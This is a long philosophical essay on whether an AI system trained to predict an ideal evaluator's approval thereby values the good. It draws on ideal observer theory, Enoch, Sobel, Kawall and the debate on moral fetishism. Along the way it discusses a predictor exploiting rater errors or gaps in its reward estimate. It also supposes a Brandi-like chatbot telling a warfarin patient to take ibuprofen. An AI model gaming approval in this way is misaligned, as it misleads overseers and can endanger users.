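# When modelling an ideal evaluator amounts to valuing the good, and when it does not

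## The argument that modelling an ideal evaluator amounts to valuing the good

An AI system can arrive at good behaviour by evaluator-modelling or by value-tracking. A system that models an evaluator works out what some person or scoring program would approve of, and does that. A system that tracks value responds to whatever is good about its options, regardless of who approves. People who build and test AI systems care about the difference because the two kinds of system can behave alike for a long time and then start to behave differently. According to one argument, the two cannot differ if the modelled evaluator is ideal, meaning fully informed, impartial and wise. The reasoning is that such an evaluator approves of exactly what is good, so a system that aims at its approval values the good. The argument takes its ideal evaluator from moral philosophy, where it is called the ideal observer.

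A man on warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for his back. One system, the predictor, has learned what its raters like. It predicts that a rater with some medical knowledge will give a yes a low rating, so it tells the man that the combination raises his risk of serious bleeding and that he should ask a pharmacist about other painkillers. Another system, the value-tracker, cares whether the man bleeds. It gives the same answer, word for word, so nobody can tell from the text which system wrote it, and not knowing does the man no harm.

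### How training on ratings rewards both

Chat models learn much of their behaviour from ratings. Usually, people read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, and then train the chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In a common formula, if two answers have the scores r₁ and r₂, the chance that a rater prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). A lead of one point gives about a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives about 95%.

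This is a case of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) quotes Sutton and Barto's textbook, in which the reward signal "defines what are the good and bad events for the agent". The signal depends on the request and the answer, but not on why the system gave that answer, unless the grader also reads the system's reasoning. Even then, the grader scores the reasoning as written. So the predictor and the value-tracker receive the same reward for the warfarin answer.

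The two systems do not get the same ratings on every question, though. Suppose the raters are right about 97 medical questions in 100. A value-tracker with perfect medical knowledge pleases them 97 times, while a predictor with a perfect model of the raters pleases them 100 times. Ratings reward both systems but slightly favour the predictor, which seems to be a problem for anyone who hoped the procedure would produce a value-tracker. The predictor's advantage comes from the raters' three mistakes, and the argument about ideal evaluators starts by removing those mistakes.

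### Firth's ideal observer

Roderick Firth gave the best-known modern account of an evaluator without such faults in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). He proposed that to apply an ethical word to a thing is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions (quoted in Ben-Moshe, *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*). Firth's observer is omniscient, omnipercipient, disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise an ordinary human being. Campbell (2018) lists these traits in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* before defending a rival theory.

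Omniscience here covers only the non-ethical facts. An observer who also knew every moral fact would make the theory empty, since nobody learns anything from the claim that right acts are the ones approved by a being who already knows which acts are right. Firth required knowledge of all the non-ethical facts because he saw no way to say which are relevant without already using the idea of an ideal observer. Richard Brandt, another defender of this kind of theory, suggested that a fact is relevant if vivid awareness of it would change the reaction of someone who has the observer's other traits. Firth replied with the case of an observer who knows that a man and a woman are not married, but does not know that they are engaged. The news that the man has married somebody else leaves this observer unmoved, although the man has broken a promise, so Brandt's test excludes a fact that plainly matters.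 Campbell's repair is to run the test with the facts in every possible order and count a fact as relevant if removing it ever changes the reaction.

An omnipercipient observer imagines every actual fact, and the consequences of every possible act, as vividly as if perceiving them. Firth thought that people often treat strangers worse than brothers because they cannot imagine a stranger's joys and sorrows as vividly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) explains that a disinterested observer has no particular interests at all, and a dispassionate one is incapable of emotion.

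Brandt's own formula, in *Ethical Theory* (1959), is milder and comparative. For Brandt, "x is better than y" means that anyone who was fully informed and vividly imaginative about both, impartial, calm and otherwise normal would prefer x to y. Such an evaluator can help an AI system pick one answer out of fifty, because he ranks them. An evaluator who only sorts answers into right and wrong gives little help, because several may be right.

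Both accounts have eighteenth-century precedents in David Hume and Adam Smith, though scholars dispute whether either held the full theory. Hume wrote that a man who calls another vicious, and not merely his enemy, must set aside his private situation and take a point of view he shares with others. Smith wrote that people correct the judgments of the spectators around them, who may be ill informed or have a stake in the matter, by imagining an impartial spectator with no connection to either side.

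### Four quantities

To make the argument easier to check, let x be one of the system's options, such as an answer it could give the man on warfarin.

- G(x) is the goodness of x.
- A*(x) is the approval that an ideal evaluator would give x.
- A(x) is the approval that a real evaluator gives x.
- Â(x) is the system's estimate of an evaluator's approval of x.

Of these, only Â is inside the system. When the system chooses by predicted approval, Â is what it chooses by, and the distance between Â and goodness has three parts (if all four quantities share a scale):

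G(x) − Â(x) = [G(x) − A*(x)] + [A*(x) − A(x)] + [A(x) − Â(x)]

Suppose a confident but wrong answer deserves 2 points out of 10, and an ideal evaluator gives it 2. A hurried rater gives it 7, and a system that overestimates the rater's taste for confidence expects 8. The ideal score minus the expected score is −6, of which the rater's haste accounts for −5 and the system's bad guess for −1. If the system models an ideal evaluator directly, its estimate Â is an estimate of the ideal verdict A*, and the real rater's score no longer matters. A system can also exploit a gap between Â and the verdict it estimates by looking for options that raise the estimate without changing the verdict.

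### The argument in steps

1. For every possible option, G and A* agree: they rank any set of options in the same order.
2. The system always chooses the option with the highest A*.
3. So in every possible situation the system chooses as a value-tracker would.
4. To value something is to have certain functional dispositions, such as choosing it over other things; whatever has the dispositions has the value.
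5. So the system values the good.

Step 3 follows from the first two premises. From any set of options, the value-tracker chooses the one with the highest G and the system chooses the one with the highest A*. By premise 1, these are the same option (or the same set of tied options). This result is much stronger than the match on the warfarin question because it also covers situations that never came up in training, including ones that never will.

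Two systems can rank outcomes in the same order and still choose differently under risk. Suppose three outcomes have goodness 0, 1 and 4, and the ideal evaluator's approval of them is 0, 3 and 4. The choice is between the middle outcome for certain and a coin toss between the best and the worst. The toss has an expected goodness of 2 and the sure thing has 1, so a value-tracker that maximises expected goodness chooses the toss. The toss has an expected approval of 2 and the sure thing has 3, so a system that maximises expected approval chooses the sure thing. To avoid this mismatch, "every possible option" in premise 1 must include gambles, so that the ideal evaluator ranks the coin toss itself and not only its outcomes.

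Premise 1 also depends on what "wise" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the more a theorist builds into the observer, the less useful the observer becomes. If a wise evaluator is one who always judges correctly, premise 1 is true by definition, and telling a system to model such an evaluator gives it no guidance about what to do. If wisdom is left out, as it is in Firth's account, premise 1 is no longer true by definition and could be false. Firth also left out love and compassion, because he thought knowledge and disinterestedness already give a judge their benefits. Campbell doubts this, since a vindictive observer with a perfect grasp of other people's experiences would simply understand better how to hurt them. Gabriel reports a related point of Hume's, that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any ends, including harmful ones. Firth's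 observer has no particular interests and so is not vindictive. But it is hard to see why an observer with no interests and no emotions would approve of anything, and critics have raised this objection to the theory. Campbell's solution is to make the observer benevolent.

Not every form of ideal observer theory establishes premise 1, either. Taliaferro (2005), in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, distinguishes a strong version, on which "good" means "approved by an ideal observer", from a moderate one, on which the observer's standpoint is only what moral inquiry aims at. On the strong version, G and A* agree by definition. On the moderate version, people who inquire into right and wrong try to become informed, impartial and alive to everyone's point of view, but someone who managed all three could still get an answer wrong. Premise 1 is compatible with the approval either making a thing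 good or detecting that it is, because either would produce the agreement.

One objection to premise 2 is that no human or machine can know what an omniscient being would approve. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replies that it is enough to predict the observer's verdict, which does not require taking up the observer's standpoint. Similarly, someone with a good method of finding out how a bat will react does not need to be able to echolocate. Kawall grants that the observer's verdict on a white lie could depend on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri, but sees no reason to take the possibility seriously. Because his reply requires only reliability, not certainty, premise 2 is true of a real system only in most cases, and step 3 must be weakened to match.

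Kawall answers a worry from the philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, who presents it as one that shaped Hume's moral theory. The worry is that people's estimates of the ideal observer's view will differ in exactly the way their judgements of the actual effects differ. This has some force as an objection to using the observer as a shared standard, but it helps the argument about AI. If guesses about A* go wrong just where guesses about G go wrong, then a system that models the ideal evaluator and a system that estimates directly what is good will tend to make the same mistakes when their knowledge is imperfect.

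Everything up to step 3 concerns choices. The move from there to step 5 relies on premise 4, a form of functionalism, which is the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, regardless of what it is made of. How much premise 4 proves depends on what the role includes. On a thin version the role is choice alone, so two systems that choose alike in every possible situation value the same things, and step 5 follows. On a thicker version the role also includes what a state responds to inside the system and how it connects with the system's beliefs. The predictor reasons from the facts about warfarin to what the ideal evaluator would say, and from that to an answer, while the value-tracker goes straight from the facts to an answer. If both are persuaded that the ideal evaluator has made a mistake, the predictor repeats the mistake and the value-tracker does not. Under premise 1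 the ideal evaluator never makes mistakes, but a system can still believe that it has made one, because systems can believe impossible things. So a defender of the argument must either rely on the thin version or show that premises 1 and 2 also rule out such beliefs.

A critic who rejects functionalism about valuing can accept step 3 but go no further. Such a critic could use an objection Taliaferro mentions, that a person making a moral judgement need have no interest in how a hypothetical observer would respond. A paramedic stopping a bleed, for example, is thinking about the bleed. For safety, though, step 3 would already provide most of what anyone could want. If the predictor acts as a value-tracker would in every possible situation, no patient is worse off for having met the predictor instead of the value-tracker. The argument's practical importance therefore depends on premises 1 and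 2, which is where real evaluators cause problems.

### What each kind of evaluator does to the premises

Suppose the rater mistakenly believes that a low dose of ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. A system trained on this rater's scores learns A, which differs from A*, so premise 2 is false of that system. The defender can make premise 2 easy to meet by replacing A* with A throughout the argument. But premise 1 then becomes the claim that goodness and this rater's approval always agree, and the ibuprofen answer is a counterexample, so the argument still has a false premise.

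Rater bias weakens the same premise, and collecting more data does not correct it. Suppose raters dislike being sent to a pharmacist and take a point off every answer that does so. If their other errors are independent, with a typical size of two points, averaging over 100 raters reduces those errors to about 0.2 of a point, but the bias remains a full point. A system that closely fits the average therefore learns the bias as well.

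Some questions will also never reach an evaluator. For example, a new painkiller may come on the market after the ratings end, and when a user asks about it, nobody scores the answer. A(x) then has no value, but Â still does, because the system will extend its model of the raters to the new drug somehow. There is no verdict to compare Â with, and we cannot tell from the ratings whether the system extends its model towards what the raters would have said, what an ideal evaluator would say, or something else that fitted the old ratings equally well. The absence of an evaluator therefore makes premise 2 hard even to test.

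If the evaluator is ideal, premise 2 is true by stipulation, and the objections shift to premises 1 and 4. Kawall (2013) explains in *Ideal Observer Theories* that philosophers choose an ideal observer's traits to remove the flaws that spoil ordinary judgement: false beliefs, missing information, bias in one's own favour, and inconsistency. Idealising removes a rater's errors and biases, but it doesn't provide an actual rater. No developer has ever collected a rating from an ideal evaluator, so developers who model one have always used other data, usually the words and ratings of real people.

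### Why the argument is attractive all the same

Gabriel compares several things that AI could align with, including instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and, last, values. In practice, Gabriel observes, developers would have to align AI with "some set of beliefs about value, not with value itself". Gabriel makes this point to set aside the dispute over whether objective values exist. If they do, and people's beliefs reliably track them, that is one good reason to align AI with those beliefs. If they do not, a community's moral beliefs still help its members cooperate.

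The observation removes the value-tracker's apparent advantage over the predictor, which was that it responds to goodness itself rather than to somebody's opinion. The value-tracker also acts on an estimate, its own belief about G, which it formed from much the same human writing and ratings as the predictor used for Â. If beliefs about value are all that anyone can put into a machine, the remaining choice is whose beliefs to use. Gabriel adds that people could be mistaken, so no AI becomes ethical just by learning from existing choices. Together, these points make the ideal evaluator the obvious candidate, since it would supply beliefs about value with the mistakes removed. Gabriel instead looks for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept.

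The observation does not establish step 5. A doctor can act only on beliefs about a patient's health, but still wants the patient to be healthy. A value-tracker and a predictor differ in what evidence they look for when they are in doubt. If both doubt an answer about warfarin, the value-tracker looks for evidence about bleeding, while the predictor looks for evidence about its evaluator. If the evaluator is ideal, the predictor's search also leads to bleeding, because an ideal evaluator would care about it. If the evaluator is a hurried rater who likes confident prose, the predictor does better to examine how confident the answer sounds.

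## Enoch's watch: whether an ideal evaluator detects the good or makes it so

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets a man who is prosecuting his own father and feels certain that piety requires it. He asks the man whether the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Socrates wants to know which fact explains the other. A complete list of what the gods love would not settle this, because on either answer they love all the pious acts and no others.

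Premise 1 of the argument, that goodness and an ideal evaluator's approval always agree, leaves the same question open. On the constitution reading, the approval makes a thing good. On the detection reading, a thing is good or bad regardless of who approves of it, and an ideal evaluator reliably finds out which. The constitution reading makes goodness what philosophers call a "response-dependent" property. Jurjako (2024), in *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, gives the usual form of definition: a thing has the property if and only if it tends to produce a certain response in certain people under certain conditions, and it has the property because of that tendency. Someone who holds the detection reading can accept that a thing is good if and only if it has such a tendency, while denying that the tendency is what makes it good.

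### Why anyone charges a watch

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, argues that the constitution reading has trouble explaining why the evaluator should be ideal. Someone who wants to know the time sensibly prefers a watch with charged batteries, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a flat battery can make the watch wrong. If the watch's reading made the time what it is, a watch that stopped at ten past four would make it ten past four for as long as it stayed stopped. Charging the batteries would correct nothing, because, as Enoch writes in a passage that Sobel (2009) reproduces in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading".

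The hurried rater who liked confident prose is like the watch. The obvious reason to replace him with someone informed and impartial is that haste and bias produce wrong verdicts. If "wrong" means that the verdicts fail to match what is good, then the goodness was there before he judged, and a better evaluator would detect it. A defender of the constitution reading therefore needs a different reason to replace him.

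One possible reason to idealize is that it gets the right results. People actually approve of many bad things, and an ideal evaluator would approve of far fewer. Enoch grants for the sake of argument that the idealized theory classifies everything correctly, but replies that a patient theorist could construct many theories that do, so this one needs further support. His objection has some force against lists of ideal traits, because a theorist who keeps adding traits until the verdicts look right must already have some idea of which verdicts are right.

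The philosopher David Lewis looked instead to the way people justify their judgements of value. Somebody unsure whether a job abroad would be good for her tries to imagine living there, and puts more trust in the desire she has afterwards. Perhaps the theory only extends this habit to its limit. Enoch answers with an invented doctrine, the Ideal Prophet Theory. Its supporters do not believe in God, but they hold that an act is religiously required if and only if a prophet in ideal conditions would sense it as required. To explain why the conditions should be ideal, they point out that religious people already trust prophets more in some conditions than in others. But religious people do this because they think a prophet in those conditions is better at detecting what God requires. Their practice therefore supports the view that prophets detect religious requirements, and Enoch thinks ordinary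 moral practice supports a similar view of value. On this account, people who try to imagine an option fully are trying to find out something that was already true.

Enoch makes an exception for revisionary theories. A revisionary theorist concedes that ordinary talk about value presupposes independent facts, denies that there are any, and offers response-dependent value as the best replacement. This theorist can keep the practice of idealizing without the belief that once explained it. The exception is large because, as Sobel observes, many of the best-known defenders of such accounts, including Lewis and Richard Brandt, presented them in this spirit. But if the theory replaces the ordinary notion of goodness, an AI system that tracks ideal approval tracks the replacement. Someone who wanted to know whether the system values the good in the ordinary sense still needs a reason to accept the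 new sense.

### What the extra information is for

Sobel offers a reason for idealizing that is not on Enoch's list. It comes from the theory of well-being, specifically the view that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she were fully informed. Someone who wants to find out which flavour of ice cream she likes best can cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste does not always spoil the same one. She can do all this double-blind, with no idea which flavour ought to win. The precautions show her what each flavour is like, and her liking then determines which one wins.

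The independent fact in this story is how pistachio tastes to her, not which flavour is best. Sobel, borrowing a phrase from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, says the idealized person has a "perfect forecast" of her options. A woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are badly matched, wants the marriage as she imagines it. In Sobel's view, she does not really want the marriage she would get. That is a reason, internal to the theory, to give authority to the desires she would have if she knew.

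This is a good answer to Enoch's watch example. Charging the batteries improves the watch's response, which makes sense only if there is a correct response for it to match. Better information improves what a person is responding to but leaves the response up to her. Sobel also doubts that defenders of full information were secretly trying to reach answers they already had. Hardly anyone can work out what a fully informed person would want, so idealizing would be a strange way to secure a particular answer.

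The ice cream example may make the issue look easier than it is. The taster presumably already wanted to eat something she would enjoy, and she learns from the tasting only which tub to buy. If so, the information helps her find the means to an end she already had, but it doesn't show that informed desires should decide between ends. An anonymous referee raised a version of this objection with Sobel, who replies that it cannot be Enoch's complaint. Enoch demands a justification even from theories that start from people's actual basic desires and use information only to find the means, because those theories also let some desires count and not others. Sobel's reply works against Enoch, but it doesn't answer the referee's objection if someone else raises it.

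Enoch also claims that if value depends on people's responses, the natural choice is their actual responses, since the appeal of such theories is that they tie a person's good to the person as she is. Sobel finds this unconvincing. Visitors who ask locals where to eat do not regard the desires they form after hearing the answer as somebody else's. Similarly, a person who would love butter pecan if she tried it already has a connection with it.

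In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a reply to Sobel, Enoch notes that philosophers who ground value in people's responses rarely count all actual responses, but privilege some of them. On this framing, Sobel has to explain why a desire's accuracy about its object should give it authority over what is good. One answer is that an accurate desire is really a desire for that object. That answer is fairly natural if desires make things good, but to someone who doubts that they do, it will sound like a description of the privileged desires and not yet a reason for privileging them.

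Even if Sobel is right about well-being, the reply justifies the ideal evaluator's full information and, with it, the vivid imagination on Firth's list of traits, but not impartiality. A judge deciding where a fence goes could perfectly forecast life on both sides of it and still favour the side where his sister lives. The constitution reader needs a separate reason for impartiality, and Hume's distinction between calling a man vicious and calling him an enemy suggests one. If moral words exist to express a view that others can share, partial responses are the wrong kind to give those words their meaning. But this reason appeals to what people are doing when they moralise, so Enoch could raise the case of the prophet again.

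### Colour, jokes and the possibility of error

Jurjako replies to Enoch more directly, arguing that people can sensibly idealize even when a property depends on their responses. The main example is colour. Hues form a circle, in which red shades through orange into yellow and eventually back to red, while wavelengths of light form a line. Different mixtures of wavelengths can also give the same person the same experience of colour. Facts like these have led many philosophers to think that to be red is to tend to look red to normal viewers in normal light.

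Nobody who accepts a response-dependent theory of colour thinks that a red car changes colour in a car park lit by orange lamps. The theory explains why it is still sensible to wait for daylight, which is among the conditions under which looking red makes a thing red. Jurjako imagines a woman who has always checked colours in daylight because she took them to be intrinsic to objects. She reads the science and adopts the response-dependent theory. She has no reason to trust her old method less, since the new theory vindicates it. Her method aimed at a truth that one careless glance could miss, but that truth could still depend on how things look to people. On this view, Enoch confuses how people find things out with what makes them true.

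According to Jurjako, idealizing does presuppose the possibility of error. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man who wants a gin and tonic picks up a glass without knowing it contains petrol. He thinks he has a reason to drink it, but he is wrong, even if all his reasons come from his own desires. Jokes work the same way. Being funny surely depends on what amuses people, yet a listener can laugh at a pun in a politician's retort, then learn that she misheard the heckler and there was no pun. If idealizing always revealed an independent fact, funniness would have to be such a fact, and hardly anyone believes that.

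Jurjako also disputes the claim that ordinary moral practice is committed to independent facts. In surveys by Jennifer Wright and colleagues, most of the people who classed stem-cell research or assisted suicide as a moral issue still regarded disagreement about it as a matter of personal opinion. Enoch had said in advance that such opinions carry little weight, because the commitments built into the practice are what count. But the argument about the prophet relied on what religious people believe, and it is hard to see why their opinions should reveal the commitments of religious practice if people's opinions about morality do not reveal those of moral practice. In *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako (2026) considers Yifan Sun's suggestion that the surveys are neutral between the two views. That would be enough for Jurjako, since neutrality would already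 remove Enoch's premise.

Attila Tanyi objects to the comparison with colour because little of importance changes when people revise their theory of colour, whereas reasons that turn out to depend on us might lose their authority and stop being reasons at all. Jurjako replies that the revision gives up only mind-independent authority, and expects moral practice to survive without it, but admits that this is a guess about people. Jaffro, in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, objects instead that a moral response is not a response in the sense that seeing a colour is. A responsible person deciding whether to break a promise has several considerations to weigh, while seeing a tomato as red involves no weighing. The colour half of the comparison is also open to dispute, since *The Metaphysics of Color* defends the minority view that colours are objective.

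Enoch's general claim still fails, because the joke alone shows that people idealize without assuming an independent fact. But these points do expose a gap in Jurjako's reply. The possibility of error is a reason to have some ideal conditions, but it doesn't determine which ones. Jurjako suggests that evolution helps to fix them for colour, since colour vision presumably evolved because it helped animals recognise food and mates by day, but nothing similar fixes the traits of an ideal evaluator.

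### An evaluator who overlooks the hens

The constitution reading supports the argument about AI better than the detection reading does. On the constitution reading, goodness (G) and ideal approval (A*) are the same quantity, so a system that chooses by ideal approval chooses by goodness, just as someone who fills a glass with H₂O fills it with water. On the detection reading, they are two quantities that agree as a good watch agrees with the time. A defender of the argument then has to show that information and impartiality lead to correct verdicts, even on options nobody has thought of yet, and that the list of ideal traits is complete.

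Suppose a farmer asks an AI system how to house ten thousand hens. Cages would make each egg a cent cheaper, but in a barn the hens could walk about and spread their wings. The system's developers have trained it to predict the approval of an evaluator who knows every non-ethical fact, vividly imagines the experience of every person, favours no person over another and never contradicts himself. Much of this list could have come from Firth, but Firth's observer vividly imagines everything, including the hens' lives. The developers wrote "person" because they were thinking about fairness between users. Their evaluator gives the barn 6 points out of 10 and the cages 7, because of the cheaper eggs, so the system recommends cages. Suppose, though, that the barn does deserve 6 but the cages deserve only 2.

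On the detection reading, the cages are bad because of what they do to the hens, and the developers' mistake was to specify an evaluator that cannot detect this. It may be right about warfarin, fences and nearly everything else that concerns only people, so testing it on such questions would not reveal the fault. The developers can repair the list by starting with evidence that the hens suffer and the judgement that their suffering is bad, which together count directly against a list that ignores that suffering.

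On the constitution reading, the answer depends on whose approval makes things good. If the developers' list defines goodness, then the cages are good, the supposed score of 2 was a mistake, and the system has tracked the good perfectly. Most people would rather give up the list. The constitution reader can also give it up, by saying that the approval that makes things good belongs to another evaluator, one who cares about animals. The system was then wrong by five points about the cages, as on the detection reading. The right evaluator's approval always matches what is good, but that doesn't help developers who have specified the wrong evaluator.

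The constitution reader must also say why the evaluator who counts hens is the right one. "Because hens matter" sounds like an appeal to a fact that holds whatever any evaluator thinks, as Enoch suspected. Sobel's perfect forecast helps up to a point. Ten thousand lives in cages are a large part of the farmer's option, so an evaluator who has not imagined them does not have the option accurately in mind. The evaluator must therefore consider the hens' experience, and this requirement does not assume that the experience is bad. But the forecast adds only knowledge, and Campbell's vindictive observer had plenty of that. An evaluator who knows exactly how a cage feels to a hen, but is impartial only among people, can still approve of cages.

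The constitution reader can also defend the change by analogy with colour. If someone's definition of normal light made fresh grass look grey, we would correct the definition rather than conclude that green has nothing to do with eyes. A firm reaction against the cages could likewise serve as a clear case that helps settle which evaluator people had in mind. But people agree about the colour of grass, and Jurjako allows that responses to reasons probably vary more from person to person than responses to colour. Many people have bought eggs from caged hens for years without any such reaction. If the reactions that fix the ideal evaluator include their indifference, the constitution reader must either accept the cages or find a reason to discount that indifference.

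The farmer's system will not discover the omission by learning more about hens. If it reads a thorough study of how caged birds suffer, it will correctly predict that its evaluator, who already knew all this, still prefers the cages. A value-tracker that had recommended cages out of ignorance would change its answer after reading the same study.

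## Alicia and Brandi: two reasons for seeking a saint's approval

The farmer's system recommends cages because it predicts that its evaluator would approve of them. That doesn't tell us why it wants approval, which people can want for very different reasons. Kawall (2004), in *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty*, imagines two women who try to do whatever saints such as the Buddha or Albert Schweitzer would approve of. Alicia wants to do what is right, and thinks right acts are the ones such people would approve of. Brandi has noticed that saints are popular and would love Schweitzer to think she is cool. If they predict the saints' approval equally well, they will do the same things, such as visiting sick neighbours and handing in lost wallets.

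Most people would say that Alicia and Brandi value different things. But according to the thin version of functionalism, valuing something is only a matter of choosing it, so their values differ only if they would choose differently in some possible situation. Kawall describes such a situation while defending the constitution reading against an objection about motives. On that reading, the approval makes a thing good.

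### Zangwill's objection

The motive of duty is the desire to do what is right because it is right. Zangwill (2001), in *Against Moral Response-Dependence*, argues that this motive cannot survive if rightness is a matter of somebody's approval. Anyone who pursued rightness, understanding what it was, would then be pursuing approval, which is usually a shallow reason for doing something like visiting the sick. Zangwill thinks the problem remains however sensitive and well informed the judges are, because people who act from duty are not trying to win such judges' approval.

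The objection does not apply to what Zangwill calls normative theories, on which a thing is good if it deserves approval. People understandably want their acts to deserve approval, so these theories are compatible with the motive of duty. But some feature of an act must make it deserve approval, and that feature, rather than anyone's response, then explains why the act is good. Zangwill concludes that responses do not help explain goodness in such theories, and Kawall tentatively agrees.

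On the remaining theories, goodness is just a tendency to win approval from certain people in certain circumstances. On the analytic version, this is part of our concept of goodness, so anyone who has the concept knows it, much as anyone who understands "bachelor" knows that bachelors are unmarried. People who pursue the good would then knowingly pursue approval, and Zangwill thinks only a cynic would accept this as a description of his own motives.

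On the synthetic version, the tendency is the underlying nature of goodness, and people can use the word "good" without suspecting this, just as people drank water without knowing that it was H₂O. Someone who has never heard of the theory can therefore still act from duty. Zangwill objects that learning the theory would destroy that motive, whereas, in a line that Kawall quotes, "uncovering that essence cannot be debilitating". It would be odd if people could act from duty only until they learned what goodness is.

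### What Alicia does when she changes her mind

Kawall replies that the objection treats all approval alike. Schweitzer's approval of an act of love has little in common with a teenager's approval of smoking. It also matters whose approval a person seeks. Billions of religious believers equate what is right with what God approves of. Even if that theory is false, it doesn't make them shallow, and hardly anyone thinks it made Martin Luther King's motives cynical.

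Alicia's attitude to the saints is similar. She seeks their approval only because she thinks rightness consists in it, and Kawall says she would stop if it did not. Brandi would continue, because she only wanted the saints to like her. A swindler who wants the approval of virtuous people so that others will trust him with their money would also continue.

We can test for a difference between Alicia and Brandi by changing what they believe. Suppose someone convinces both women that the approval of the virtuous has nothing to do with what is right, without changing anything else they think about saints. Alicia loses interest in Schweitzer's verdict and Brandi does not. We change their beliefs because, if rightness consists in approval, there is presumably no possible situation in which one occurs without the other. They could still be convinced otherwise, even if their new belief is necessarily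 false. So although Alicia and Brandi have always done the same thing, there is a possible situation in which they would not, and even the thin functionalist can say that they value different things.

We can run the same test on the chatbot that a man on warfarin asks about ibuprofen. Suppose the chatbot chooses its answers by predicting an ideal evaluator's verdict, and its developers make it believe both that the evaluator would now approve of telling the man to go ahead and that the evaluator's verdicts have no bearing on what is right. A chatbot like Brandi tells him to go ahead. One like Alicia stops consulting the evaluator and relies on whatever else it believes about right and wrong. A value-tracker never cared about the verdict, so it still warns him about the risk of bleeding. The Alicia-like chatbot probably warns him too, so this question alone wouldn't distinguish it from the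 value-tracker.

Asking the chatbot why it wants approval would be a much weaker test, because Brandi could recite Alicia's reasons, and she would have a motive to if she thought the saints would like to hear them.

The test also assumes that the system has some idea of rightness apart from the evaluator's approval. Alicia has such an idea, since she says in another of Kawall's dialogues that she basically understands morality and is unsure only about some finer points. She can rely on that understanding if she gives up on the saints. But if a system's only idea of "right" is "what the evaluator would approve", nobody can convince it that the two differ, just as nobody can convince a competent speaker that some bachelors are married. The test therefore works better on the synthetic version of the theory than on the analytic one.

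An independent grasp of morality could also help with the hens. After reading how caged birds suffer, an Alicia-like system might start to doubt that *this* evaluator's approval makes an act right, while a Brandi-like system would have no reason to care.

### Why a saint disapproves of torturing puppies

Kawall thinks that a careful choice of judge can make approval worth having without any further fact to justify it. His example is a theory on which jokes are funny if the comedian John Cleese would find them funny. The theory would ignore Cleese's laughter when he was very drunk or under threat, and his silence when he had missed a reference. Without these impairments, Kawall says, there are no grounds for faulting Cleese's judgement. Similarly, on his view, an act is right if a virtuous, fully informed and unimpaired observer would judge it right.

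Zangwill commented on an earlier version of the paper that such observers might simply be good at detecting moral facts. Most people, if asked why they disapprove of torturing puppies, would say that the puppies suffer and that suffering is bad. If suffering was bad before any observer disapproved of it, the observer's approval explains no more than it did in the normative theories that Kawall agreed to set aside.

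Kawall takes his answer from a 2002 paper by Hallvard Lillehammer. Someone comparing jokes with insults notices that jokes give pleasure, comes to favour them for that, and from then on chooses by looking for the pleasure. The pleasure guides the choice just as an independent reason would, but we don't have to say it was a reason before the person cared about it. Likewise, a benevolent observer disapproves of the puppy's suffering because that is what benevolent people are like, so the suffering explains the disapproval even though it was not bad before the observer disapproved of it.

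This makes the constitution reading consistent, but it now relies heavily on the observer's virtues. Kawall therefore needs an account of which traits are virtues that doesn't appeal to the observer's approval. He suggests, for the sake of the example, that they might be the traits a person needs in order to flourish, but he doubts that this will work in any straightforward way. Without a better account, the observer's benevolence could still exclude the hens.

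On Kawall's answer, the observer cares about the puppy directly, whereas Alicia, as described so far, cares about what the observer would think. An AI system that models such an observer would therefore represent someone who minds the suffering, but might not mind it itself. Whether this is a fault resembles a question that moral philosophers have debated for thirty years under the name of moral fetishism.

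### De dicto, de re and Smith's charge

The sentence "I want a sloop" can mean two things. I may want to own a sloop, any sloop, or I may want a particular boat in the harbour that happens to be a sloop, whether or not I know the word. *Smith on Moral Fetishism* (Lillehammer 1997) uses this example, from W. V. Quine, to explain two ways of wanting to do what is right. A person who wants it *de dicto* wants to do whatever is right, under that description, while a person who wants it *de re* wants to do particular things that are in fact right, such as keeping a promise or comforting a friend.

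Michael Smith argues in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that the de dicto desire is "a fetish or moral vice". He imagines a libertarian voter whose friend convinces him that his basic political values are mistaken. The voter concludes that he should support the social democrats and, because he is good and strong-willed, becomes motivated to do so. Externalists think that a moral judgement cannot motivate anyone without a separate desire. According to Smith, they can explain the voter's reliable change of motivation only by attributing to him a general desire to do whatever is right, from which all his other moral desires derive. Smith thinks this gets good people wrong, because they care directly about honesty, justice and their children's welfare. He compares the externalist's good person to the husband in Bernard Williams's example, who can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning. Williams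 says the husband has "one thought too many" if he thinks both that she is his wife and that morality permits him to save her.

Many of Smith's critics describe people who behave better because they have the de dicto desire. In one of Lillehammer's cases, a woman who is tired of her husband and momentarily indifferent to his feelings meets somebody charming at a party, but decides against an affair because it would be wrong. In another, a father learns that his son is a murderer who will go to the gas chamber if the police find out, and reports him because he believes it is right. It would be strange to insist that a good father must also have a direct desire to send his son to his death. Carbonell (2013), in *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish*, adds a detail to Williams's example. If the husband could reach his wife only by driving his boat through twenty swimming children, she would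 surely want him to have the second thought.

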